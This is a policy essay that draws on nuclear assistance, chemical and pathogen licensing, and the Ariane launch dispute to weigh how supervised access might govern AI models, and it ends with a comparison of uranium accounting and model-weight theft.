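Miller accepts that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks two political effects offset this. They closely match the detection and leverage effects. An energy programme has visible buildings, foreign contractors and inspectors, so a weapons programme beside it is harder to hide. The energy programme also depends on imports that suppliers can cut off.

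To study detection, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the programme in 14.8 per cent of assessments of countries with power reactors and 51.5 per cent of assessments of countries without them. They overestimated it in 48.1 per cent and 15.2 per cent respectively, so they were right about 37 per cent of the time with reactors and 33 per cent without. Nuclear power led analysts to exaggerate programmes they might otherwise have missed, and made them only slightly more accurate.

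Exaggerated suspicion might deter a government as much as accurate suspicion. However, every country in this sample was pursuing weapons, so the figures cannot show how often analysts suspected countries that were not. If suspicion falls on every country with a reactor, a government gains less by behaving well. The sample also contains only assessments that the United States chose to declassify, so it may leave out the worst failures. Analysts seem to have made fewer errors of both kinds where reactors were already running than where they were still under construction.

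The United States was also more likely to punish countries with energy programmes. It imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which such a country was pursuing weapons, compared with 8.9 per cent for countries without an energy programme. The difference remained when Miller allowed for whether the country was an American ally or adversary and for the stricter laws that followed 1976. The figures cover only countries that had already begun a weapons programme, so they do not measure how many others the risk of punishment deterred from starting.

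Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. An agreement may provide a few years of training and then lapse, leaving the recipient with knowledge and no further assistance to lose. A power station needs fuel and spare parts for decades, so the recipient still has assistance to lose. Miller suggests the restraints are much stronger for energy programmes than for the wider range of help Fuhrmann counted.

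### Who asks for help and who gets it

Suppliers do not give nuclear assistance at random, which is a difficulty for all of these studies because recipients already differ from other countries before the assistance arrives. A government may ask for civilian assistance because it already wants a bomb (reverse causation), and suppliers have their own reasons for choosing recipients (selection).

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 20 out of 100 governments want a bomb. Half of those 20 will start a weapons programme with or without help, and the other 80 never will, so help has no effect.

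| Who receives help | Recipients that start a programme | Other countries that start one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of those that want a bomb, 30% of the rest | 6 of 36 (17%) | 4 of 64 (6%) |
| 10% of those that want a bomb, 30% of the rest | 1 of 26 (4%) | 9 of 74 (12%) |

Nuclear assistance that has no effect on weapons programmes appears to encourage them if governments that want bombs seek it out, and appears to prevent them if suppliers turn those governments away. Researchers can correct for differences they can measure, such as wealth or the number of recent military disputes, but they have no good measure of how much a leader privately wants a weapon.

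Fuhrmann's own evidence suggests that the first row is closer to what happened. In his dissertation, states that were pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology, and states that had legally renounced weapons were less likely to. His study of suppliers' motives explains part of this. He argues that suppliers help their allies and their enemies' enemies, and that democracies help other democracies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has its own reason to want a bomb. Threats might therefore account for both the help and the weapons programme, which would fit his finding that the link between them is strongest among threatened states.

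If suppliers mainly used nuclear help to strengthen their friends, that also complicates the idea of a bargain, because many recipients never had to choose between access and weapons. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a consistently enforced condition would achieve.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons defends nuclear assistance on different grounds in *Supply to Deny* (2020). She argues that the United States used it to persuade countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a benefit that researchers overlook if they only count weapons programmes. This need not contradict Fuhrmann's finding that states with legal commitments received less, because a supplier that uses help to win over reluctant countries will give more of it to those that have not yet joined. But membership has value only if it changes what members do, and a government that never wanted a bomb gives up very little by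 signing. Gibbons's argument is strongest for undecided countries, where membership brought in inspectors and made it harder to change course later.

Selection could also have made nuclear energy programmes look less likely to lead to weapons in Miller's data. If suppliers had refused to build reactors in the riskiest countries, those countries would be counted as seeking weapons without an energy programme. He found only two attempts to stop a country from getting a power reactor, in Libya and Iran, and only the one in Libya succeeded. Both countries had already started weapons programmes. Compared with other countries, those with nuclear energy also traded less and received less American aid, so they were not obviously easier to pressure. However, they were more likely to have nuclear-armed allies, which gave them less need for a bomb.

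A better test would look at cases where help stopped for reasons unrelated to the recipient's intentions. The American decision in 1974 to stop taking enrichment orders comes close, since it resulted from a shortage of capacity. But oil prices had just risen sharply and India had just tested a nuclear device, so the decision's effect would be difficult to isolate even if it had affected more countries.

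### The programmes that stayed out of sight

A government might prefer not to have a nuclear power station if it expects inspectors to come with it. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run its own gas centrifuges, which need no reactor and have almost nothing visible from outside. According to Miller's summary, most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

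Reactors are harder to hide than centrifuges, but some states have hidden them for a while. North Korea began building its plutonium reactor around 1980. The United States spotted the construction in 1982, recognised in 1984 that the reactor was large enough to produce useful amounts of plutonium, and was convinced only in 1989 that the country wanted weapons. By the time international pressure began in 1992, the IAEA thought North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Israel and Syria also built reactors secretly, and neither had an energy programme as cover. American intelligence partly missed Iraq's enrichment work in the 1980s because it expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor.

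These cases support premise 3 for declared activity and count against premise 6, that no comparable unsupervised source is available. They also suggest that the good record of nuclear power stations in Miller's result may be partly due to the most determined governments avoiding them. If so, supervision reduced misuse in the supervised channel by diverting some of it elsewhere. Miller warns that stopping a country from starting an energy programme does not solve the problem, because a secret programme may be just as likely to succeed and gives the United States less influence over it.

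Technical ability alone does not determine whether a state builds nuclear weapons, which makes Kemp's argument less alarming. Spaniel notes that more than five times as many states could develop these weapons as have done so, and he attributes the difference to agreements in which rivals offered concessions. The concessions he means go beyond nuclear technology, however, and some of these states may never have wanted a bomb.

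### How help reached the bomb in India and Pakistan

In the 1950s Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water, which let the reactor run on natural rather than enriched uranium. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. Between 1958 and 1964 India built a reprocessing plant with chemical equipment bought in the United States and Europe, and American training helped its staff operate the plant. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor and described the explosion as peaceful.

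The effect of assistance is unusually easy to trace in India's case. Suppliers had sold or taught nearly all of this technology for civilian use, when they still regarded reprocessing as an ordinary part of nuclear energy. Fuhrmann cites Roberta Wohlstetter's observation that the help came before India had shown much interest in explosives, which makes it less likely that India sought the help because it already wanted a bomb. But India also had capable scientists and a powerful reason to want a bomb after China tested one in 1964, so it might well have reached the same point later without Canada's help.

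India's experience is less informative about supervised help, because there was hardly any supervision. It also shows how the choice of what to count affects the statistics. Fuhrmann counts research reactors as assistance, but Miller does not count them as part of an energy programme. Miller's main variable therefore excludes the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's first test.

Suppliers did punish India. Canada ended its cooperation by 1976, and the United States imposed sanctions later in the decade, then waived them because it had other priorities in the region. In 2005 the United States agreed to resume sales of reactor parts and fuel, partly because it wanted India as a counterweight to China, even though India had kept its weapons and still had not joined the treaty. Losing access for about thirty years was not a trivial penalty, but other governments could reasonably conclude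 that suppliers would forgive a big enough country.

In Pakistan, even help with finding uranium ore could contribute to a weapon. Pakistan launched its weapons programme in January 1972, eleven months before its first power reactor began operating. The reactor came from Canada and ran on natural uranium, so Pakistan had a civilian reason to look for deposits at home, and the IAEA helped it prospect. Canada cut off the reactor's fuel supply in 1976, which made domestic uranium more valuable. Pakistan could use uranium from the same ore to fuel the reactor or to supply its enrichment centrifuges, and safeguards at the time largely did not cover mining.

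Pakistan could not use uranium ore in a bomb until it could enrich it, and the IAEA did not help with enrichment. Pakistan built its centrifuges using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from Urenco. Prospecting aid therefore removed one of several obstacles, and nobody can say how long that obstacle would have lasted without it. The aid mattered because it weakened suppliers' leverage, since a country with its own mines can refuse conditions that it would have to accept if it depended on foreign uranium.

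The United States blocked some of Pakistan's purchases, including a reprocessing plant that France had agreed to sell. It also imposed sanctions in the late 1970s, but waived them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it needed Pakistan's cooperation.

### How suppliers used their leverage in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes before they started building nuclear power stations, so nuclear energy cannot have prompted either to seek weapons. But the United States could put pressure on both countries by threatening their nuclear energy programmes, because they imported most of their energy and the oil crisis of 1973 had made nuclear power central to their economic plans.

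South Korea wanted to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, which would have ruined South Korea's plans for energy independence. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a power reactor, said it would not go ahead with the sale unless South Korea gave up the reprocessing plant. South Korea cancelled the French purchase in 1976 and ended its weapons programme later in the decade.

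There is direct evidence of how officials in Taiwan reasoned. At a 1977 meeting about how to respond to American pressure, most of those present said that Taiwan had to accept the American demands because nuclear power would soon produce half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. This is almost exactly the leverage effect that premise 4 describes, since the officials knew what Taiwan would lose and that the United States could take it away.

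However, both countries also relied on the United States for their defence, and it threatened to withdraw that support too. Miller thinks the fear of losing American protection and aid played a key role in both decisions. Because the threats came together, the cases do not show that a fuel cut-off alone would have been enough. A country that supplied only fuel, and had no troops in South Korea or arms to sell to Taiwan, would have had much less bargaining power.

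The pressure did not remove Taiwan's wish for a bomb either. Taiwanese scientists resumed secret work in the 1980s, and the United States forced them to stop again in 1988 after a senior figure in the programme defected. The United States still had enough leverage to close the programme, but somebody first had to reveal that it existed. Taiwan has since made a firmer promise. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes a later cooperation agreement with the United States in which Taiwan gave up making nuclear fuel altogether.

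Sweden is a better example of an offer that changed a country's course before a crisis. In the late 1940s it designed its energy programme to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By the early 1960s this plan was a problem, because the United States supplied Sweden's heavy water under an agreement whose spirit ruled out military use. Officials also found that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water would be a better investment. The United States had kept enriched uranium cheap to encourage this choice. The new reactors produced plutonium less suited to weapons, and buying American fuel for them meant accepting American inspections.

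Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but cheap fuel made it more expensive to keep that option open. This looks like substitution, since a supervised source of energy replaced an independent one that could also have served a weapons programme. The offer could work even if Swedish leaders still wanted a bomb, because most of their engineers could get what they needed without one.

Over time, customer countries can also develop a domestic lobby against seeking weapons. Japan's nuclear companies and their allies in government have long wanted to protect foreign trade. After North Korea's test in 2006, industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb, because it might endanger their plans for reprocessing fuel. Fuhrmann expected nuclear establishments to push governments towards weapons, and they may have done so in South Africa, but Japan's nuclear establishment had a profitable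 civilian business to lose.

South Africa also shows why leverage depends on the target believing that compliance will restore what it has lost. From the mid-1970s the country faced sanctions over its nuclear programme and apartheid. Its leaders concluded that giving up the weapons programme would not end the sanctions, so the pressure gave them no reason to stop. Similarly, the threat of losing access to an AI model will not deter misuse by a user who expects to lose access whatever they do.

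### Fuel, training and factories

Separating finished services, training and production technology makes the record look less contradictory. A finished service here means a power reactor that runs on imported fuel, where the supplier keeps the means of making the fuel. The table applies the three premises about supervision to each kind of help.

| | Would anybody notice misuse? (premise 3) | Would losing access hurt? (premise 4) | Does the help outweigh the restraint? (premise 5) |
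|---|---|---|---|
| Finished services | Usually, at the declared plant | Yes, if the country relies on the power and the supplier would really stop | Probably not, unless the country can also reprocess |
| Training | Hardly ever | Only if the country still needs more | Possibly, and the benefit lasts |
| Production technology | At declared plants, within the limits of accounting | Less and less as the country becomes self-sufficient | Often, if the country wants a bomb |

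The evidence is most encouraging for finished services, where Miller's figures are consistent with the events in Taiwan. Most customers have no reprocessing plant for their spent fuel, and they attract attention if they try to buy one. In the 1970s, the United States opposed proposed sales of reprocessing or enrichment technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in each case it at least partly blocked the sale or secured stricter safeguards. Premise 4 is the weak point, because France and India acquired weapons alongside energy programmes without facing sanctions that were both severe and lasting. Miller concludes that much depends on the threat of costly sanctions.

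The threat to withhold nuclear help now depends on more suppliers. Miller reports that American companies had export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, and that Russia dominated the market. A customer that breaks its promises to one supplier may be able to turn to another. The main exporters all belong to a group that asks buyers to accept safeguards, but its members do not always agree about when to punish a customer. The United States can still threaten to withhold other benefits, such as trade or military protection, but those threats would have little to do with nuclear help.

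The studies disagree most about training, where the selection problem is also worst. Nobody can inspect what a scientist knows or take it back when she goes home. Fuhrmann's cases from South Africa and North Korea make it plausible that training sped up weapons work. But thousands of scientists from countries that never sought a bomb have had similar training, and a government planning a weapons programme has good reason to send students abroad. Training probably helps a government somewhat once it has decided to build a bomb, but the evidence that training leads governments to make that decision is much weaker.

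Production technology has the worst record. In Kroenig's study, countries that received it acquired weapons more often than those that did not. South Africa, India and Pakistan all made their weapons material in plants that they had justified as part of their energy programmes. A supplier can stop selling parts, but a country that can make its own fuel no longer needs to buy it. Inspectors can watch the declared plant, but the people who learned to run it can build another elsewhere.

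Even so, most countries that developed such plants did not build a bomb. Miller cites data on 21 countries that had enrichment or reprocessing facilities but never acquired nuclear weapons. Fifteen of them also had nuclear energy programmes. Some, like Japan, have remained close to the capability for decades. All these studies count such countries as successes, because they record whether a country pursued or built a weapon, not how quickly it could build one. After forty years of abstaining, a country with separated plutonium and trained engineers could still build a weapon much faster than a country without them.

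## Licensed access to chemicals, pathogens and satellite launches

Most buyers of nuclear technology are governments, or companies that governments watch closely. Chemicals and pathogens have many more users, including private factories, universities and hospitals, and officials have licensed access to them for decades, so they are a better guide than nuclear technology for an AI provider with thousands of customers. Satellite launches have fewer users, but they resemble access to a hosted model because the launching country sells a service and keeps the rocket.

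### Trading chemicals under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. It has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check compliance. The rules are the same for every member, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons.

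The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. A member may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The ban itself covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, so the schedules mainly determine what companies must report and which sites inspectors visit.

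Companies that handle more than a set amount of a scheduled chemical declare it to their government, which reports to the OPCW every year. A site that makes a Schedule 3 chemical has to declare it above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200 tonnes. They may also visit large plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, since some of these could switch to making weapons. For these two kinds of plant, the convention limits how many inspections a country can receive:

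Most inspections in a year = 3 + 5 per cent of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20

A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year, but one with 1,000 can receive only 20, so inspectors would visit an average site there once every 50 years.

Members may trade Schedule 1 chemicals only with one another, and since 2000 the same has been true of Schedule 2 chemicals. Anyone selling a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member needs a certificate from the buyer's government stating who will use it and for what, and promising that nobody will resell it abroad. A country that stays outside the convention therefore restricts its own chemical industry's trade. *Article XI Economic and Technological Development* requires members to apply the convention in a way that "avoids hampering the economic or technological development" of other members, including their peaceful exchange of chemicals,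 equipment and information. The OPCW calls promoting this trade while upholding the ban "a very delicate balancing-act".

### Why states joined, and why Syria cheated

The trade rules probably influenced the United States. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for ratification in 1997, warning that staying outside the convention could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the prospect of lost trade helped persuade it to accept inspection, not to give up weapons it wanted to keep.

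Wasil, Barnett and colleagues list support for peaceful chemistry among the benefits that attract members to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention also has more than 180 members, despite having no inspectors and no comparable restrictions on trade with outsiders, so it is hard to tell how much such benefits matter. Many governments never wanted either kind of weapon and gave up little by joining.

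Inspectors can document compliance more easily for weapons that governments have admitted having. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that all of it had been destroyed. But as with Iraq's declared uranium, this could not prove that the declarations were complete.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, weeks after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Syria joined because of that threat and Russian diplomacy, and Article XI played almost no part. The government gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that is not on the convention's schedules, so tighter control of scheduled chemicals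 would not have kept it from the Syrian air force.

In 2021, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office, but still treated it as a member for trade. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that stricter measures failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. Members waited until November 2023 to recommend that governments stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, its successor let inspectors visit suspected sites that Assad had never declared, which the penalties had not achieved.

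To find hidden weapons, any member of the convention may request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a summary from India's national authority. Wasil adds that the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, even in Syria. A member that requests one might have to reveal its intelligence, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but Wasil reports that the OPCW did not officially investigate.

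For ordinary chemical companies, the convention supports premise 1, that lawful use meets the actor's need, and premise 2, that the supervised supply is a close enough substitute. It supports premise 3, that somebody would notice misuse, only for declared plants, and even there the risk of inspection may be small. Syria counts against premise 4, because its government was fighting for survival and had a powerful protector, so it had little to fear from losing its privileges. Chlorine counts against premise 6, that no comparable unsupervised source is available, because it is easy to obtain.

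### A treaty without inspectors and a licence with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies on voluntary exchanges of information and consultation between governments. The Soviet Union belonged to it from the start while secretly running an enormous weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed. The United States later rejected a proposed system of verification, partly because inspectors might have learned companies' secrets. Joining the treaty therefore exposes a government to hardly any observation, so membership can do little to make violations easier to detect.

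Some countries supervise their own laboratories much more closely. In *Pathogen Security*, Morse (2015) traces the American rules to a fraud in 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria from a commercial collection, using a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. No law then stopped him from having the bacteria. The supplier checked his identity before approving his account, and it sent the bacteria. It became suspicious mainly because he rang to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

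Congress responded in 1996 with a law on select agents, a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Laboratories had to register if they sent or received one. After somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the same strain. The list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that only kept samples it already had did not have to register. New laws in 2001 and 2002 closed this gap by regulating possession and use as well as transfers.

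A laboratory must tell the Federal Select Agent Program which agents it wants, who will handle them, and what work they will do and where. Officials inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which normally lasts up to three years. The FBI checks each person's records for disqualifying facts such as criminal charges, unlawful drug use and certain findings of mental illness. The laboratory keeps inventories and needs permission to transfer an agent. For the most dangerous agents, it must also assess staff before and during their access, train them to report suspicious behaviour, and keep the material behind three physical barriers.

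The program's figures for 2024 suggest a small, closely watched community:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People approved for access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted during the year | 4,210 |
| People refused as "restricted persons" | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Matters reported to the FBI for possible investigation | 14 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

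There were 234 approvals for every refusal. Seven of the 18 people refused were in the country unlawfully. A records check can find facts like this, but not an intention that has left no record, though some people with something to hide may never apply.

Nobody reported a theft in 2024. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010 that also found no thefts, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. The FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the missing sample during processing. These findings are encouraging about the security of shipping and storage, but laboratories can report only the thefts they notice.

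### Why inventories fail for living things

Weighing a plutonium stock can reveal a theft because a bomb needs several kilograms, and a thief who takes 8 kg leaves the stock 8 kg lighter. Bacteria, however, reproduce, so a thief can grow a large supply from a sample too small for anyone to miss, and the original stock can grow back. The laboratory's inventory would show the same number of vials before and after the theft.

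Many of these organisms also live outside laboratories. In 2024, laboratories notified the program 1,484 times that they had identified a select agent or toxin in diagnostic and other tests. Morse accepts the criticism that people with some training could collect many of the organisms from nature, and that licensing may give a false sense of security about them. Licensing is more useful for smallpox, which no longer circulates. The list also has gaps for synthetic material. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* observes that it covers whole genomes but not every dangerous fragment.

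So premise 6 fails for many pathogens, though it holds for a few. Premise 3 is weak even inside a licensed laboratory, because supervisors who cannot account for the material have to concentrate on people and rooms. The anthrax letters are the obvious test of how well that kind of supervision works.

### The anthrax letters and the trusted insider

The anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland, had sent them and acted alone. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department closed it in 2010.

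Investigators collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain from laboratories and looked for four rare genetic markers that they had found in the spores from the letters. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced each to a flask in Ivins's care. Other people had access to material from the flask, but the FBI said it had ruled them out. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, including unusual late hours Ivins spent in his laboratory before the letters went out.

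The FBI had asked the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, to review its methods. The council's committee reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The markers might have arisen separately in another culture, and investigators had not explored this possibility enough. The committee concluded that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the case, say whether Ivins was guilty or implicate anyone else.

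If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attack, vetting failed badly. Stricter checks came into force only after the attack, but they probably would not have stopped him. He had no criminal record, and he kept working with dangerous pathogens for several years under the new rules. A panel of behavioural experts later studied his medical records and concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him. The newer requirement to keep assessing staff who handle the most dangerous agents is a response to this weakness, and Morse confirms that the anthrax investigation played an important part in its design.

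The FBI's theory of his motive is an even bigger problem for premise 4, that the threat of losing access deters misuse. Investigators believed that Ivins feared for the future of the anthrax vaccine programme he had spent much of his career on, and thought an attack would revive interest in it. On that theory, he valued his access so much that he attacked to protect it. Funding for anthrax research rose afterwards. The case also counts against premise 5, since lawful work had given the attacker his skill and material, and the restraints on him did not outweigh that help.

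A single case is weak evidence of how often insiders misuse their access, and thousands of other people have had similar access without anyone linking them to an attack. But an AI provider deciding how far to trust its vetted users has to consider both how rare such insiders are and how much damage one could do.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of any offer

The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo already had lawful access to science. The cult recruited chemistry and biology graduates who could have had respectable careers, and it had enough money to buy equipment and ingredients through companies it controlled. Its members had turned down the kind of life that supervised access is meant to make more attractive.

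The cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in the Kameido district of Tokyo in 1993, but the strain it used was harmless and nobody became ill. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. The difficulty of obtaining or preparing an effective weapon may therefore have saved more lives in 1993 than any offer of supervised access could have.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so the attack does not show that it failed. Detection also partly worked. Neighbours had complained of strange smells near the cult's compound in 1994, and police later found chemical traces of nerve gas in the soil there. A newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The police planned a large raid for 22 March, and the cult attacked on 20 March, apparently to disrupt the investigation.

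Premises 1 and 4 fail for Aum, as they do for any committed attacker. Premise 3 fits the case better, since evidence was noticed months before the attack, but nobody acted on it in time. The front companies also show how vetting can fail. Like Harris's letterhead, they made a dangerous customer look like an ordinary one, and a supplier who checked only that the company existed would have missed the danger.

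### What licensing cost lawful scientists

Every rule meant for someone like Harris also applies to thousands of people who want to develop vaccines. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for harm to research by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. They compared these with papers on a common bacterium that the laws did not regulate. The last column is calculated from Morse's figures for the number of papers produced per million dollars of funding.

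| Subject of research | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Unregulated bacterium | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. If the costs of anthrax and Ebola research would have risen by the same factor of 1.5 without the laws, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Even these figures probably exaggerate the effect of licensing. Morse notes that the study did not allow for changes in the type of research, such as more animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding also grew quickly after 2001, and new money often takes years to produce papers.

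Dias and colleagues found that the field did not shrink. More papers appeared each year, more institutions took part and new researchers arrived, though many of them did not stay. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. In interviews, scientists described slower collaboration and more paperwork. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20 per cent of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to work with others, and about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security.

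Most of these scientists still supported the rules. Morse cites a later survey in which 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check the most effective part of the system. Many also worried that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers. That fear supports premise 4 for honest users, but it also shows that leverage can burden people who intend no harm.

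Delay may discourage newcomers more than cost does. The program approved seven new registrations in 2024, and one applicant had been waiting since 2019. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations. The three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Having fewer laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens may well be safer.

This record supports premises 1 and 2 for most scientists, who accepted supervision and continued their work. But they could not lawfully do the same work without a licence. A security tester who dislikes the terms of a supervised AI model can often legally download a different model, so an AI provider that copied these procedures would probably lose a much larger share of its users.

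### How conditions on a launch helped create Ariane

European governments in the 1960s were in a position more like the tester's, because they could hope to build their own rocket. The United States had launched their scientific satellites free or at low cost, but it was much less generous with communications satellites, which might compete with Intelsat, an international satellite system in which the American company Comsat initially held 61 per cent. A 1965 directive barred American agencies from giving other countries help that would significantly encourage their own communications satellites.

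A rocket that launches satellites can be adapted to carry a warhead, but some American officials hoped that access to space technology would reduce other countries' demand for weapons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to draw countries into space technology as a way of "diverting energies from the development of nuclear systems". This policy relied on the substitution effect. It did not stop France from testing its first nuclear ballistic missiles in 1967, although American help with rockets had been too limited for this to be a fair test.

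In 1968 the directors of Symphonie, a French and West German project for two communications satellites, asked NASA to launch them. NASA agreed, for a fee, provided that the satellites were experimental and that any later use followed Intelsat's rules. The directors took this to mean that the United States would refuse to launch a commercial European satellite. They therefore favoured a European rocket, though it would be more expensive and less certain to work.

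Later American promises kept changing. In October 1970 the United States said it would launch a European satellite system unless Intelsat's members objected. Europeans understood this to require a two-thirds vote against them, or 52 of the 77 members. In February 1971 the United States said that Europe would instead need a two-thirds vote in favour, which meant winning the support of 52 members rather than the 26 it had thought were enough. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the change.

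European governments responded by agreeing to prefer European rockets that cost up to 25 per cent more than comparable foreign ones, and to pay more than that if the United States refused a launch. In July 1973 they approved the Ariane rocket.

André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, thought that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. According to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, Hubert Curien, who led both the French and European space agencies, said that Symphonie had helped bring about the decision. Both men knew the programme well, but they also had reason to be proud of it, and Airbus is an interested party in European space technology.

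Their account is plausible but too simple. In 1964, before Symphonie, Europe had already set up an organisation to build its own launcher, and France wanted independence in space and defence whatever the United States offered. Britain thought American rockets were better value. The 1973 agreement also depended on a trade in which West Germany got support for a space laboratory and Britain for a maritime satellite. The American conditions still mattered, because they gave supporters of a French rocket a much better argument for making other countries pay for one.

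The case weakens premise 2, because permission to experiment was a poor substitute for a commercial service. It also weakens premise 4, because the Europeans responded to the threat of losing access by becoming less dependent. Premise 6 held at first, when Europe had no reliable rocket, but the terms of the offer helped undermine it. But the conditions mainly protected Intelsat and American companies from competition, and the Europeans had not misused anything. Stable conditions aimed only at military use might have caused less resentment.

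Europe's previous rocket had failed in 1971 and governments had cancelled it, so Symphonie still needed an American launch. France and West Germany accepted the restriction in June 1974, almost a year after approving Ariane, and NASA launched both satellites. By the mid-1990s, Ariane was launching most of the world's commercial satellites.

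## How copyable models differ from nuclear material

An AI developer can answer a customer's requests without giving her the model's weights, just as NASA could launch the Symphonie satellite without giving Europe a rocket. Europe still built its own rocket, Ariane, but it first flew in December 1979, more than six years after governments approved it. A security tester who dislikes the terms of a supervised model can download a replacement the same afternoon. Nuclear customers have never had such an easy alternative, because uranium cannot be downloaded. But uranium is also much harder to lend than a model, so not all the physical differences count against supervision.

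### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of uranium cannot be in two places at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a store holds 50 cans of highly enriched uranium with 5 kg of uranium-235 in each, and a thief takes one can. Elsewhere, a developer keeps the weights of its best model in one file, and another thief copies it. The balance that inspectors use at nuclear plants reveals only the first theft:

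Uranium unaccounted for = (250 + 0 − 0) − 245 = 5 kg

Weights unaccounted for = (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0 files

| | Uranium store | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner has left | 49 cans | The original file, unchanged |
| What the thief has | One-fifth of a significant quantity | The whole model |
| Copies the thief can make | None | As many as he likes |
| If the police recover the stolen item | The thief has nothing | Other copies may remain |

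A thief who has taken one can of uranium must return for four more before he has a significant quantity, and a single inventory count in the meantime would reveal the loss. Copying an AI model takes only one visit and leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn of the theft. A thief can also steal bacteria without changing a laboratory's inventory, but he has to keep them alive and grow them, whereas a copied model file works immediately.

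A developer can instead measure how much data leaves its computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, says Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, stealing the weights this way would take about nine days. Customers would hardly notice the limit, because written answers are tiny compared with the weights. For weights, this is the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting, but it would not stop an engineer from carrying them out on a disk.

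Model theft is one of seven security risks of letting independent evaluators examine a closed model, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Some evaluators only send requests and read the answers, while others need to see the weights. Developers restrict access because they fear leaks, so evaluators lack the information they need to check whether a model is dangerous.

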